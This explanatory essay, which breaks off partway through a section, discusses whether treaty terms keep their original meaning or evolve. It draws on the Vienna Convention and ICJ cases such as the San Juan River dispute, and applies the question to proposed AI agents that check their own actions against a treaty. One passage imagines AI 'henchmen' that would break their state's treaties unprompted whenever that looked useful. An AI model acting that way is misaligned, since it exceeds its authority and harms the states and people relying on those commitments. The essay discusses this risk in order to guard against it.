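# Fixed or Evolving Meaning in Treaties Enforced by AI

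## What does it mean for a treaty's meaning to change, and why must an AI enforcer choose?

Treaty interpretation means establishing what an agreement between states requires of them. Treaties can stay in force for a century or more, and in that time people change how they use the words. In 2009, the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over an 1858 river treaty. The judges had to determine whether a right to navigate for "commerce" covered only trade in goods, as Nicaragua said the word had meant in 1858, or also carrying tourists.

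Lawyers have two broad answers to a question like that. The interpreter can give the word its fixed meaning, which is the one it had when the states concluded the treaty (also called a contemporaneous or static reading). Or the interpreter can use evolutive interpretation, which gives the word the meaning it has when someone applies the treaty, even if that meaning has changed since signing. International courts have used both approaches.

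The interpreter in these disputes is a judge, a diplomat or a government lawyer. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that AI agents interpret treaties too, by checking their own plans against a treaty and refusing to break it. Such agents are one kind of AI enforcer, an AI system that applies a treaty's terms to conduct and acts on the result by refusing, blocking, reporting or penalising. Any AI enforcer would face old words and new uses, as courts do, and would need some rule for choosing between the two readings.

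### How lawyers read a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called and whether it consists of one document or several. The convention is itself a treaty, but its rules of interpretation also count as customary law, so they bind states generally, not just those that joined. This matters for any agreement on AI because the United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the US State Department has nonetheless repeatedly described the convention as a statement of existing law.

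A party to a treaty is a state that has consented to be bound by it and for which it is in force. The parties can amend the treaty by agreement. If a treaty has many parties, an amendment does not normally bind a party that has not agreed to it.

Under the general rule in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their "ordinary meaning" in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes, and certain documents that accompanied the treaty's conclusion. The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about how to read or apply the treaty, any later practice that establishes their agreement on its meaning, and any relevant rules of international law that apply between them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning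 governs.

Article 32 allows supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the preparatory work (the drafts and negotiating records) and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use these to confirm a reading reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

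Article 31 doesn't say at what date to take the "ordinary meaning", though the drafters could have supplied one, as they did in other articles. Article 53 voids a treaty if, "at the time of its conclusion", it conflicts with the most basic norms of international law, and Article 48, on errors, refers to the same time. The other materials an interpreter can use don't settle the date either. Preparatory work comes from the negotiations, later agreements and practice come from after the treaty was concluded, and the "relevant rules" of international law carry no date. Two interpreters could follow Article 31 conscientiously, one with a dictionary from the year of signing and the other with this year's, and disagree about what a state may do.

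### A specimen clause

An example makes it easier to see what can shift. The following clause is an invention, and comes from no real treaty or draft:

> "Each Party shall refrain from training an advanced AI system, meaning one whose training uses more than 10^26 operations, except for peaceful scientific purposes."

The clause contains a number, 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), and two technical terms. "Training" is the process by which developers produce an AI model from data, and "operations" are the individual calculations, such as additions and multiplications, that computers perform during training. The clause does not specify which kinds of calculation count. It defines "advanced AI system" by the number, so it should not matter if engineers later consider a system of that size primitive.

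"Peaceful scientific purposes", by contrast, is a generic term, a word or phrase for a class of things or activities whose contents can be expected to change. The parties could not have listed every peaceful scientific purpose at signing, and presumably did not try.

### Five things that can change

People say that a treaty's meaning has changed to describe several different kinds of change: in the facts, in how people use a word, in the law around the treaty, in moral opinion, or in the parties' own agreement about what they meant.

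New facts are the easiest to deal with. *Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation* (Djeffal, 2016) explains why, using a triangle from linguistics. Its corners are the sign (here, the treaty's words), the meaning, and the referent, which is whatever in the world the words refer to. Words connect to the world only through their meaning. Interpretation goes from the words to their meaning, and application goes from that meaning to the world.

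Suppose that ten years after the specimen clause enters into force, a state laboratory founded after signing trains a weapons-design model with 2 × 10^26 operations, on a type of chip that is also newer than the treaty. The clause forbids the run, and its words still mean what they meant at signing. An official who reaches that conclusion has applied an unchanged meaning to new facts, which is not evolutive interpretation. The practical effect can still be large. If computing becomes cheap enough for runs of that size to become routine, the clause will cover far more conduct even though its meaning has not changed.

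Some scholars deny that interpretation and application can be separated, since people often work out what a rule means by trying it on a case. Djeffal accepts that the two are usually intertwined but thinks lawyers can still usefully separate them, and points to European Union law, where the Court of Justice rules on what a provision means and national courts then apply it. That seems right up to a point, but some cases will still be borderline. For example, readers might disagree about whether counting a novel chip's basic step as one "operation" or fifty is a question of engineering fact or of meaning.

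A change in how a word is used is a different matter. For example, engineers might use "training" at signing only for adjusting a model's internal numerical settings, and later also for long practice sessions in which a finished model builds up notes while its settings stay the same. Under the later usage, the same treaty sentence forbids more. Evolutive interpretation is possible here, and Djeffal describes it this way: "The words in the treaty stay the same, their meaning is altered." It is harder when a treaty has authentic versions in several languages. The Vienna Convention presumes that a term has the same meaning in each version, but a word's meaning may change in English while its Chinese counterpart keeps the old one.

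The surrounding law can change while everyday usage does not. For example, the same states might conclude a second treaty under which no work for armed forces counts as "peaceful", while scientists go on using the word as before. Under Article 31, an interpreter of the specimen clause would have to take that rule into account if it was relevant and applied between the parties.

Moral views can also change without any change in the law or in dictionary definitions. People might come to see research into mass persuasion as a form of aggression, and so as not "peaceful". This kind of change is familiar from human rights treaties, and it is part of why the European Court of Human Rights treats the European Convention on Human Rights as a "living instrument".

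Lastly, the parties may reach a new agreement. They might sign a note stating that "operations" includes low-precision arithmetic, which would be a subsequent agreement. Or, without signing anything, they might apply the clause in a way that shows they agree on its meaning, which lawyers call subsequent practice. If they instead replace 10^26 with 10^27, that is modification, which changes the obligation itself rather than how it is read. Djeffal distinguishes amendment and modification from interpretation by whether the treaty's words change, but concedes that the distinction is less clear in concrete cases, because a bold enough reading can have the same effect as a new text.

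The parties authorise a change in a treaty's meaning when they agree on a reading. But if usage, other law or moral opinion shifts without any party deciding anything about this treaty in particular, somebody has to decide whether that shift changes the treaty's meaning.

### An agent that reads the treaty before it acts

In Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal, that somebody would often be a machine, at least in the first instance. They use the term "treaty-following AI" for AI agents that generally obey the state deploying them but refuse actions that would breach a designated treaty. An AI agent here is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries out a long task without step-by-step direction, using tools such as web search. Treaty-following AI adapts the earlier idea of law-following AI, which O'Keefe and others developed for domestic law.

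The motive is distrust between states. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about AI "henchmen", agents so loyal to a government that they would break its treaties whenever this looked useful, even without an order. A government that meant to keep its word would struggle to prove it, because outsiders could not tell whether it had ordered a breach or its agents had acted on their own. If the agents refused to break the treaty, states could make believable promises with less intrusive inspection of each other's secrets.

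One way to build such an agent is to use a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a defence ministry's medical laboratory instructs its agent to launch a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations for a model that designs vaccines. The agent would first check the instruction for treaty problems and find that the run exceeds the limit in the specimen clause. It would then work through the plausible readings of the exception, considering whether vaccine design counts as "peaceful" when soldiers will get the vaccine first. If the text left the point in doubt, the agent would consult further legal sources and rank the readings. Finally, it would estimate how likely the run was to breach the treaty, compare that with the level of legal risk the parties had agreed to accept, and proceed or refuse.

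The agent's further sources depend on the treaty's design. If the agent applies the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, it needs access to later agreements, records of state practice, other international law and sometimes the negotiating history. Alternatively, the parties can write their own rules of interpretation into the treaty, perhaps with a tribunal whose rulings guide the agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi find nothing in the Vienna Convention that expressly restricts who may interpret a treaty. They argue that even if "good faith" describes a state of mind no machine has, this would make the rules harder for an agent to apply but wouldn't disqualify it as an interpreter.

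In law, the agent's reading would be only an internal compliance check that binds nobody else, but in practice it could matter more than a judgment. A court reads a treaty after states have fallen out over it, hears both sides and publishes its reasons. The agent reads the treaty before acting, and its reading determines whether it goes ahead. If it wrongly refuses the vaccine run, the other parties have nothing to complain about, and no case may ever arise. If it wrongly allows the run, the model may already exist by the time anyone objects. Maas and Olasunkanmi also imagine each agent making tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, far more than a court would.

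This is still a long way from use. Maas and Olasunkanmi write that current agents are probably too brittle and unreliable for direct implementation, and have in mind more capable ones that they expect in the near to medium term. Agents have improved since 2025, but states would still have to negotiate such a treaty. They would also need a way to verify that the other side's agents follow it, and keep following it each time a new model replaces an old one, which the proposal leaves as an open problem. Scale AI marketed Defense Llama, one existing product the proposal cites, as trained on data that includes the law of war, but a model trained that way is still far from an agent that refuses to breach a particular treaty.

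Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to having a language model police its own actions by writing out legal reasoning. They argue that a model predicts text and does not weigh legal risk as a judge would, and they call the approach "merely advanced prompt engineering". They would put the limits outside the model, in access controls that fix what an agent can do regardless of the text it generates.

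They have a good case for the number in the specimen clause. Once someone has decided what to count, a counter that halts a training run at 10^26 operations needs no legal argument. Their case is weaker for "peaceful scientific purposes", because somebody has to decide which purposes qualify and turn that decision into a list. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012), the commentary edited by Dörr and Schmalenbach, points out that applying a legal rule presupposes some understanding of its scope. This is as true of a programmer writing permissions as of a judge.

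The objection therefore doesn't remove the choice between fixed and evolving meaning, and it is hard to see how any design could avoid it. Negotiators can leave a phrase vague to get a treaty signed, but a court, as Djeffal observes, has to reach a decision. An AI enforcer must also decide every time the phrase comes up. It could refer hard cases to a human official, but then the official must choose, and the system still needs a way to identify the hard cases.

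If the treaty omits the rule, the enforcer's design still settles the question, though this is an inference about machines that courts have not tested. A list of permitted purposes stays the same until somebody rewrites it, so by default it fixes the phrase's meaning as of the day it was programmed, not the day the treaty was signed. A language model might instead lean towards the usage in the recent text it was trained on, and its replacement might read the phrase differently again without anyone intending the change. On Djeffal's definition, a change of reading can be evolutive interpretation even if the interpreter never announces or intends it. Drift is the broader term for a change over time in the meaning an enforcer applies, without formal amendment, whether or not anyone authorised it.

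## When do courts keep the original meaning of a treaty term, and when do they let it change?

International courts have no settled preference between fixed meaning and evolutive interpretation. *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (Guillaume, 2009) lists five earlier decisions that kept a term's original meaning, four that let the meaning evolve, and one that did some of each. Guillaume, a former president of the International Court of Justice, was appointed by Nicaragua in its river dispute with Costa Rica as judge ad hoc (a judge whom a state may choose for one case when the bench has no judge of its nationality).

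Attempts at a general rule have had little success. In 1975 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, resolved that interpreters should use the usual methods to decide whether a concept has its meaning at drafting or its meaning at application, which gives them no new rule for choosing. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, had a 1964 text tying interpretation to the international law in force when the states concluded the treaty, but later removed those words. Still, on Guillaume's reading of the decisions, the judges all say they are following what the parties intended when they concluded the treaty.

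### Four decisions that looked back

The case usually cited first is a 1928 arbitration over whether the island of Palmas, between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia, belonged to the United States or the Netherlands. The United States had acquired its claim from Spain in 1898, and Spain's claim went back to its explorers' discovery of the island in the sixteenth century. The Swiss jurist Max Huber, the sole arbitrator, held that a legal fact must be judged by the law of its own time, so sixteenth-century law determined what rights discovery gave Spain. But he also held that a right continues only if it meets the conditions the law later requires. By the nineteenth century, the law expected a state to exercise real authority over territory it claimed. Huber ruled for the Netherlands because it had done so on Palmas.

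Lawyers often quote only the first part of Huber's rule, which supports fixed meaning. The second part supports evolving meaning, at least for rights that last. Neither part is directly about what words mean.

In 1952, the International Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of "disputes" in a case between France and the United States over Morocco. An 1836 treaty let the American consul in Morocco decide "disputes" between US citizens or people under US protection. France, which then ran most of Morocco as a protectorate, said the word covered only civil cases, since a crime is an offence against the state. The United States said it covered criminal cases too. The Court looked at what the word meant when the United States and Morocco concluded their treaties of 1787 and 1836. Morocco at that time drew no clear line between civil and criminal matters, so the Court found that "disputes" covered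 both. A fixed meaning can therefore be the wider one, and in this case it also intruded further on Moroccan sovereignty.

In the Kasikili/Sedudu case of 1999, the Court kept the 1890 meaning of a treaty term but applied it using measurements from the 1990s. Botswana and Namibia both claimed an island in the Chobe river. An Anglo-German treaty of 1890 had put the boundary in the "centre of the main channel" in its English text and along the "Thalweg" (roughly, the line of deepest water) in its German one. The Court treated the two expressions as equivalent because of how people used them in 1890. It then had to decide which channel was the main one. Namibia argued for the southern channel and Botswana for the northern. Using present-day scientific knowledge, the Court compared the channels' depth, width, flow and navigability and chose the northern one, which gave Botswana the island.

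The latest of the four, Qatar v. United Arab Emirates, concerned the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which forbids distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". In 2017 the Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave. Qatar argued that "national origin" included a person's current nationality. In 2021 a majority of the Court agreed with the Emirates that it did not. The majority reasoned that origin is a bond a person has from birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that can change during a lifetime. It found support in the drafting records and in other clauses of the convention, which allow states to treat citizens and non-citizens differently. It also declined to follow the convention's own expert committee, which had come to treat some distinctions based on citizenship as discrimination. The majority did not need to decide whether a treaty term's meaning can change over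 time, but it chose the reading it drew from the original text over a later, wider one.

### "Commerce" on the San Juan River

The fullest account of when meaning may change is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). The 1858 treaty at issue gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the whole San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation on part of it "con objetos de comercio". Only the Spanish text is authoritative. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", so that the right covered boats carrying goods for sale. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce" and argued that "commerce" included contact between villages and visits by public officials, citing a nineteenth-century dictionary that gave "communication and dealings" as a second meaning of "comercio".

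The Court used evidence from the period to find the original meaning of "con objetos", the first half of the phrase, and agreed with Costa Rica that it meant "for the purposes of". Nicaragua took "objetos" to mean goods, but then the rest of the sentence, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", made no sense. The same treaty used "objetos" elsewhere to mean purposes. A peace treaty that the two states had signed a year earlier, but never ratified, used a different phrase for goods, "artículos de comercio". And in 1887, when both governments sent English translations to US President Grover Cleveland for an arbitration, both wrote "for the purposes of commerce".

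The Court rejected both sides' readings of "comercio". Costa Rica's reading would have covered almost every boat on the river, so the words "for the purposes of commerce" would have had no limiting effect. Nicaragua's fallback argument was that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, and that only this meaning was faithful to the drafters, whatever the word means now.

The Court agreed that an interpreter looks for the parties' common intention when they concluded the treaty, and that this sometimes leads to the original meaning, as in the Morocco and Kasikili/Sedudu cases. But it said a later meaning can govern in two situations. In the first, the parties tacitly agree to depart from their original intent, as shown by how they apply the treaty. In the second, they originally intended to use a term whose content could evolve, so the Court said that using the present meaning respects their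 intent.

The Court said that an interpreter must, as a general rule, presume that the parties wanted a term's meaning to evolve if they used a generic term, "necessarily having been aware" that its meaning was likely to evolve, and concluded the treaty for a very long period or without an end date. "Comercio" was generic because it referred to a class of activity. The treaty had no end date, settled a boundary permanently, and called the right of navigation perpetual. The present meaning of "comercio" therefore governed.

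Under this test, a boat carrying passengers, including tourists, is navigating for commerce if they, or someone on their behalf, pay the operator more than a token price. A boat carrying goods for sale also qualifies, even if the operator carries them free. The clause does not cover unpaid passenger trips, police boats or non-commercial public services.

The Court then found a different legal basis for some of the navigation it had just excluded. People living on the Costa Rican bank had long used the river to reach schools and doctors because overland travel was so difficult. The Court held that the two states cannot have intended to deprive them of this use when they drew the boundary along the bank, and it inferred a minimal right of navigation from the treaty as a whole. It extended the right to official boats that bring those villagers essential services. This right also rested on a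 presumption about intent, but the presumption concerned what people already did in 1858, not a change in the meaning of "commerce".

### Where the presumption came from

The Court took its reasoning from two of its earlier decisions. In 1971 it advised on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate since the end of the First World War. The League's Covenant called the well-being and development of peoples under mandate a "sacred trust of civilization". South Africa argued that mandates of this type had been close to annexation in practice. The Court replied that the concepts in the Covenant "were not static, but were by definition evolutionary". Half a century of decolonisation had followed, and the Court concluded that the aim of the trust was now self-determination and independence. It said it was interpreting the Covenant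 in accordance with the parties' original intentions, but it relied on the nature of the concepts and set out no general presumption.

In the 1978 Aegean Sea case, Greece asked the International Court of Justice to hear its dispute with Turkey over the continental shelf, the seabed beyond a state's territorial waters. Greece relied on a 1928 treaty for the peaceful settlement of disputes. When it joined that treaty in 1931, it had excluded disputes about its "territorial status". It now argued that those words could not cover the continental shelf, a legal concept that did not exist in 1931. The Court held that "territorial status" was a generic term whose meaning presumably followed the law as it developed. The exclusion therefore covered the shelf, so letting the meaning change reduced the Court's power to decide the dispute, and Greece could not use the treaty to bring its case.

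The 2009 presumption differs slightly from the 1978 one, although the Court called the earlier reasoning "fully transposable". In 1978 the generic term was enough to raise the presumption, and the treaty's continuing duration made it "even more compelling". By 2009 long duration had become part of the test. The term at issue in 1978, "territorial status", was also a legal concept, so its content could follow the law, which has identifiable sources. In 2009 the term was "commerce", an ordinary word, and the Court cited no legal development to show what it now meant. It observed only that carrying people can be commercial "nowadays".

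In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body borrowed the Namibia language for a trade case, US-Shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles, and defended the ban under a 1947 exception for measures that conserve "exhaustible natural resources". The complaining states argued that the phrase meant finite stocks such as minerals, not animals, which can reproduce. The Appellate Body held that the phrase was "by definition, evolutionary" and must be read in light of contemporary environmental concerns. It had more definite evidence than usage, since the preamble to the 1994 agreement that created the WTO mentions sustainable development, and other treaties class living species as natural resources. It found that the phrase covered sea turtles, but the United States still lost because it had applied the ban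 in a discriminatory way.

### The presumption as a procedure

A case note in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2010, *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights*, judged that the Court's reading of the navigation clause had little importance beyond the two states. Others have since treated it as a general test. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, gives generic terms, in some cases together with a long or indefinite duration, as the usual sign that parties meant a treaty to evolve. Written out as steps, the Court's version looks like this:

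1. Look for evidence that the parties meant to fix the term or to let it evolve. If the evidence is clear, follow it and stop.
2. Ask whether the term is generic.
3. Ask whether the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve.
4. Ask whether they concluded the treaty for a very long period or without an end date.
5. If the answers to steps 2, 3 and 4 are all yes, presume that they intended an evolving meaning, and apply the meaning the term has now. If any answer is no, go back to the ordinary evidence of what they intended.

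Step 4 mostly requires reading the treaty's final clauses. Step 2 is harder than it looks because so many words name a class of things. "Dispute" does, and so does "training" in the specimen clause.

Step 3 is the hardest. When the Court applied its test to "comercio", it checked that the term was generic and that the treaty was perpetual, but it did not separately examine what anyone in 1858 had been aware of. Either using a generic term automatically implies awareness, in which case step 3 adds nothing, or the Court skipped the step. A 1989 arbitration between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, the mixed case on Guillaume's list, shows how a court could examine awareness. The tribunal found that a 1960 maritime boundary agreement did not cover exclusive economic zones, which did not exist in 1960. It found that the agreement did cover the continental shelf, even as later law extended it, because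 lawyers in 1960 already knew that the shelf's limit could move seawards.

The table below runs the terms from this section through steps 2 and 4. A lawyer could dispute some of the answers.

| Term | Generic? | Long or open-ended? | Presumption predicts | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dispute" (1836) | Yes | Yes | Evolving | Fixed |
| "centre of the main channel" (1890) | No | Yes | Nothing | Fixed |
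| "sacred trust" (1919) | Yes | Yes | Evolving | Evolving |
| "territorial status" (1931) | Yes | Yes | Evolving | Evolving |
| "exhaustible natural resources" (1947) | Yes | Yes | Evolving | Evolving |
| "national origin" (1965) | Arguably | Yes | Evolving | Kept the original reading |
| "commerce" (1858) | Yes | Yes | Evolving | Evolving |

The cases that fit the presumption are weak evidence for it, since the Court built it from some of these same cases. The cases that don't fit are more informative. One could reconcile "dispute" with the presumption by saying that nobody in 1836 had reason to expect the word to narrow, but then the whole result depends on step 3, which the Court did not carry out in 2009.

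The specimen clause does not specify whether the meaning of "peaceful scientific purposes" may evolve, so step 1 does not settle the question. The phrase is generic. Negotiators of an AI treaty could hardly claim to be unaware that science changes, though they might credibly claim they thought the meaning of "peaceful" was settled. Step 4 cannot be answered yet because the clause has no stated duration. The presumption would apply if the rest of the treaty made the clause permanent, but probably not if the clause expired after five years.

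Suppose the treaty is permanent, and "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive" at signing but now means "non-military". The defence ministry's laboratory from the previous section wants to train its vaccine model. The original meaning would allow the training run, but under the presumption the current meaning applies, so the run is forbidden. The answer is definite only because the example stipulates what "peaceful" means today. In a real case, the governments would disagree about the current meaning, and the five steps include no rule for deciding whose usage counts.

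The word "scientific" could be just as difficult. James Crawford, who later became a judge of the Court, discusses a close parallel in *A Note on Bjorge's The Evolutionary Interpretation of Treaties*, published on EJIL: Talk!. The 1946 whaling convention lets states permit the killing of whales for "scientific research", and in 2014 the Court had to decide whether Japan's whaling programme qualified. The Court called the convention "an evolving instrument", but it did not update the phrase to match modern views on conservation and decided the case on the facts in evidence. Crawford remarks that the Court seems to update meanings when it hardly needs to and to hold back when the text invites change. Someone writing rules for an AI enforcer could not safely assume that using a generic term settles whether its meaning can change.

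### Is the presumed intention a fiction?

Two judges in the river case thought there was no evidence for the intention the Court attributed to the 1858 negotiators. *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2009) says that nothing the parties submitted showed that they had meant "commerce" to evolve. States can use a generic word in a perpetual treaty and still mean the word as they know it. Skotnikov accused the majority of mechanically applying the cases that favoured evolution and disregarding those that favoured fixed meaning. He also thought it unlikely that Nicaragua would have agreed, against its own interest, to a right over its river that would expand as the meaning of "commerce" did. *The Effect of the Passage of Time on the Interpretation of Treaties* (2011), an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, similarly questions whether the presumption takes full account of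 the parties' actual common intention, which interpreters are supposed to be looking for.

Guillaume objected less to presumptions in general, because parties rarely say whether they want to fix a meaning and an interpreter has to presume something. But he doubted that the Court had picked the right presumption. It could equally have presumed that negotiators had in mind the law they knew, since later law could not have influenced them. Or it could have started from the principle that limits on sovereignty "are not to be presumed", and read Costa Rica's right narrowly in case of doubt. The Court rejected this last approach because, in its view, the treaty set Nicaragua's sovereignty and Costa Rica's right against each other without ranking them.

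The choice of presumption can decide the case. In the vaccine example, the specimen clause restricts what a state may do on its own territory. Guillaume's narrow reading of such restrictions would favour a wide exception and let the run go ahead, while the Court's presumption would stop it. Skotnikov's argument about Nicaragua's interests is plausible, but it is also a presumption that the evidence from 1858 does not prove.

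Bjorge (2014), in *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention*, answers that the critics are wrong to look for a treaty's "intention" in the negotiators' thoughts. Bjorge defines it as whatever an interpreter arrives at by correctly applying the rules in the Vienna Convention to the text and the other permitted evidence. On this view, the presumption is not a claim about historical fact, so it cannot be historically wrong. Bjorge concedes that the definition is close to circular, and keeps it partly because the International Law Commission did no better.

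Bjorge's second argument, which seems stronger, adapts an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A congressman votes for a constitutional amendment guaranteeing equal protection in people's fundamental interests, but he believes it permits segregated schools because he doesn't think education is a fundamental interest. A court that later strikes down segregation goes against his concrete intention but carries out his abstract one. He had both intentions, so historical evidence can't settle which one the court should follow. Bjorge holds that the abstract intention should prevail, and cites Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who wrote in the Kasikili/Sedudu case that the task is to find the parties' general idea and "make reality of that general idea".

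This does show that a court can interpret a treaty evolutively without inventing an intention. But it is hard to know how abstractly to describe the intention. The 1858 negotiators may have intended to let Costa Rica ship goods, do business on the river, or let its people go on living beside it. The first intention excludes tourists, the second includes them, and the third includes free trips to school. The third is also close to the Court's reasoning about the villagers, which Guillaume called "extremely weak". Under Bjorge's principle, the more abstract intention is preferred, but there is no obvious limit on how abstract it can be.

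In *The ICJ and Evolutionary Treaty Interpretation*, published the day after the judgment, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic (2009) criticizes the Court on different grounds, arguing that it confused the meaning of a word with its application. "Cruel" has meant roughly a disposition to inflict suffering since the eighteenth century, but people now apply it to punishments their ancestors accepted. Similarly, if "commerce" in 1858 meant exchange for profit, and people applied it only to goods because little else was traded, then a court may extend it to tourists without changing its meaning. But if the word meant only trade in goods, Milanovic sees no reason why a later change in its meaning should expand Costa Rica's rights. He notes that "commerce" can also mean sexual intercourse. If that became its only meaning, a court that always applied the current meaning would have to hold that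 Costa Rica had lost its right to ship cargo.

No court would say so, since good faith and the treaty's purpose would rule it out. But the Court's stated rule was that the terms take whatever meaning they have each time someone applies the treaty, which would be a problem for an enforcer that took it literally. Milanovic proposes holding the core meaning fixed and letting applications change, much like Djeffal's distinction between interpretation and application. This works well when the core is clear, but for "commerce" somebody has to decide whether the core was "trade in goods" or "exchange for profit", which raises the difficulty about abstraction again.

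Djeffal is less troubled by this than the others. He studied the practice of the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, which has updated its convention far more openly, and concludes that the question has only a limited general answer and that this is a good thing. Robert Kolb, another international lawyer, explains evolution without relying on intent. According to the introduction to *Evolutionary Interpretation and International Law*, he sees it as a small-scale version of the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty.

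Djeffal's openness is defensible for judges, who hear one dispute at a time and give reasons. It is less helpful to someone who must specify in advance how thousands of automated decisions should come out. For that purpose, the presumption may be most useful as a default rule, whether or not it is historically accurate. Negotiators today can know about the presumption, unlike those of 1858, so it is fairer to hold them to it if they use a generic term in a permanent treaty and say nothing more.

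### Did the case need an evolving meaning?

The choice between original and evolving meaning probably did not change the outcome. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 13 July 2009* (2009) records that all fourteen judges, including the two who criticized the Court's reasoning, voted that Costa Rica's right covers passengers and tourists, though they reached that result in three different ways.

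The majority used the presumption. Skotnikov thought that "comercio" had meant trade in goods in 1858, citing the main definition in the Spanish Royal Academy's 1852 dictionary and commercial treaties of the period. But Costa Rican operators had carried tourists on the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had regulated this trade without protest, although it repeatedly objected to police boats. In 1994 the two countries' tourism ministers had signed an understanding about it. Skotnikov concluded from this conduct that the parties had come to agree on the wider reading, which is the first of the Court's two routes.

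Guillaume doubted that the meaning had changed at all. Boatmen on the San Juan already carried paying passengers in the 1850s, when migrants from the eastern United States crossed Nicaragua on their way to California to avoid the voyage around South America. Nicaragua admitted that this business had been especially profitable and argued only that nobody then called it "commerce". Guillaume thought the drafters had more likely meant to include it, and he saw no reason to treat tourists differently from other passengers. In a note on EJIL: Talk!, Crawford takes the same view. He had been one of Costa Rica's lawyers in the case, and Costa Rica had argued that carrying passengers was commercial even in 1858, so his opinion is not independent, but the history supports it. In a reader's comment below the note, the trade lawyer Rob Howse makes a similar point about US-Shrimp, where earlier trade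 decisions had already accepted living species as exhaustible resources.

The majority wrote that the present meaning of "commerce" would govern "even assuming" that it differed from the original meaning, but it did not find that the meaning had changed. The judgment is therefore a firm statement of principle but a poor example of a court identifying a change in meaning and acting on it.

The three routes would diverge in a later case about, for example, an operator who carries passengers free and earns money from advertisers. If people came to regard that as ordinary commerce, the majority's rule would favour covering it. Skotnikov would ask whether Nicaragua had accepted it, and Guillaume would ask what the drafters had meant by commercial purposes in 1858. Anyone who tested an AI enforcer on past judgments would face the same problem. A system that answered "passengers are covered" would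 be right, but its answer would not show which of the three rules it had followed or how it would decide a later case.

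## How can later state practice change what a treaty means?

Judge Skotnikov accepted that Costa Rica could run tourist boats on the San Juan because of how the two states had acted since 1858, regardless of what "commerce" meant then. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention provides for such arguments, covering subsequent agreements in point (a) and subsequent practice in point (b). Both require the parties to agree. Under (a), they agree through a common act, while under (b), the interpreter infers their agreement from their conduct.

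The Vienna Convention doesn't specify whose behaviour counts or how many parties must take part. The main guidance is the International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), a set of thirteen conclusions with commentary. The conclusions are not binding, but the UN General Assembly welcomed them. The Commission meant them for anyone who interprets a treaty, not only courts.

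### Whose conduct counts, and what shows agreement

Any organ of a state can produce subsequent practice. The Commission includes conduct in the exercise of executive, legislative, judicial or other functions, so a licence, statute or court ruling would qualify if it applied the treaty. Conduct by companies and private individuals isn't subsequent practice, though it may help an interpreter assess what the states did.

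The conduct must also show what the parties think the treaty means. Parties may agree not to apply a clause for a time, or settle on a working arrangement, without taking a view on what the clause means. Suppose that during a pandemic every party to the specimen clause ignores the others' oversized vaccine runs. They may all think the runs serve "peaceful scientific purposes", or they may think the runs are unlawful but have more urgent concerns. An outsider would see the same conduct either way, but it is practice under point (b) only if the parties think the runs are lawful.

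The International Law Commission defines agreement as a common understanding that the parties "are aware of and accept". It doesn't have to be legally binding. The International Court of Justice had already required both awareness and acceptance in the Kasikili/Sedudu case. The Masubia, a people from the Namibian side of the river, had long farmed the disputed island, and Namibia offered this as practice confirming its reading of the 1890 boundary. The Court said Namibia had to show that the farming was linked to a belief among the authorities on its own side that the treaty put the boundary in the southern channel, and that the authorities on the other side knew this and accepted it. Namibia did not satisfy the Court on this, so the Court did not count the farming as such practice. It also did not count a British officer's 1912 report that favoured Botswana's channel, partly because Britain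 had apparently never shown it to Germany, the other party to the treaty.

Some parties can take part in later practice just by staying silent. According to the Commission, silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". For example, if a state sees a neighbour openly apply their boundary treaty against its interests, it would normally be expected to object. But the Commission won't presume that a state accepts an expert committee's reading of a treaty just because it didn't answer the committee's report. Many treaties have such committees, and a government would have to write many replies if failing to rebut a report meant accepting it.

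Once an interpreter has found an agreement, its weight depends on how clear and specific it is and, for practice, on whether and how the parties have repeated it. If some parties object, the practice falls outside point (b). An interpreter can still consider it under Article 32, which also covers the preparatory work and requires only one party's conduct to count as practice. But an interpreter *shall* take account of practice under Article 31 and only *may* under Article 32. The Commission adds that practice under either article can be evidence of whether the parties meant a term to evolve, so it can also bear on the presumption about generic terms.

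### Majority votes in the whaling commission

Treaties with many parties often have a standing body, such as a conference of the parties, that meets and votes. The Commission says that a decision by such a conference counts under Article 31(3) only so far as it expresses agreement in substance about how to interpret the treaty. The form of the decision doesn't matter, and even a decision by consensus may only offer the parties a range of practical options.

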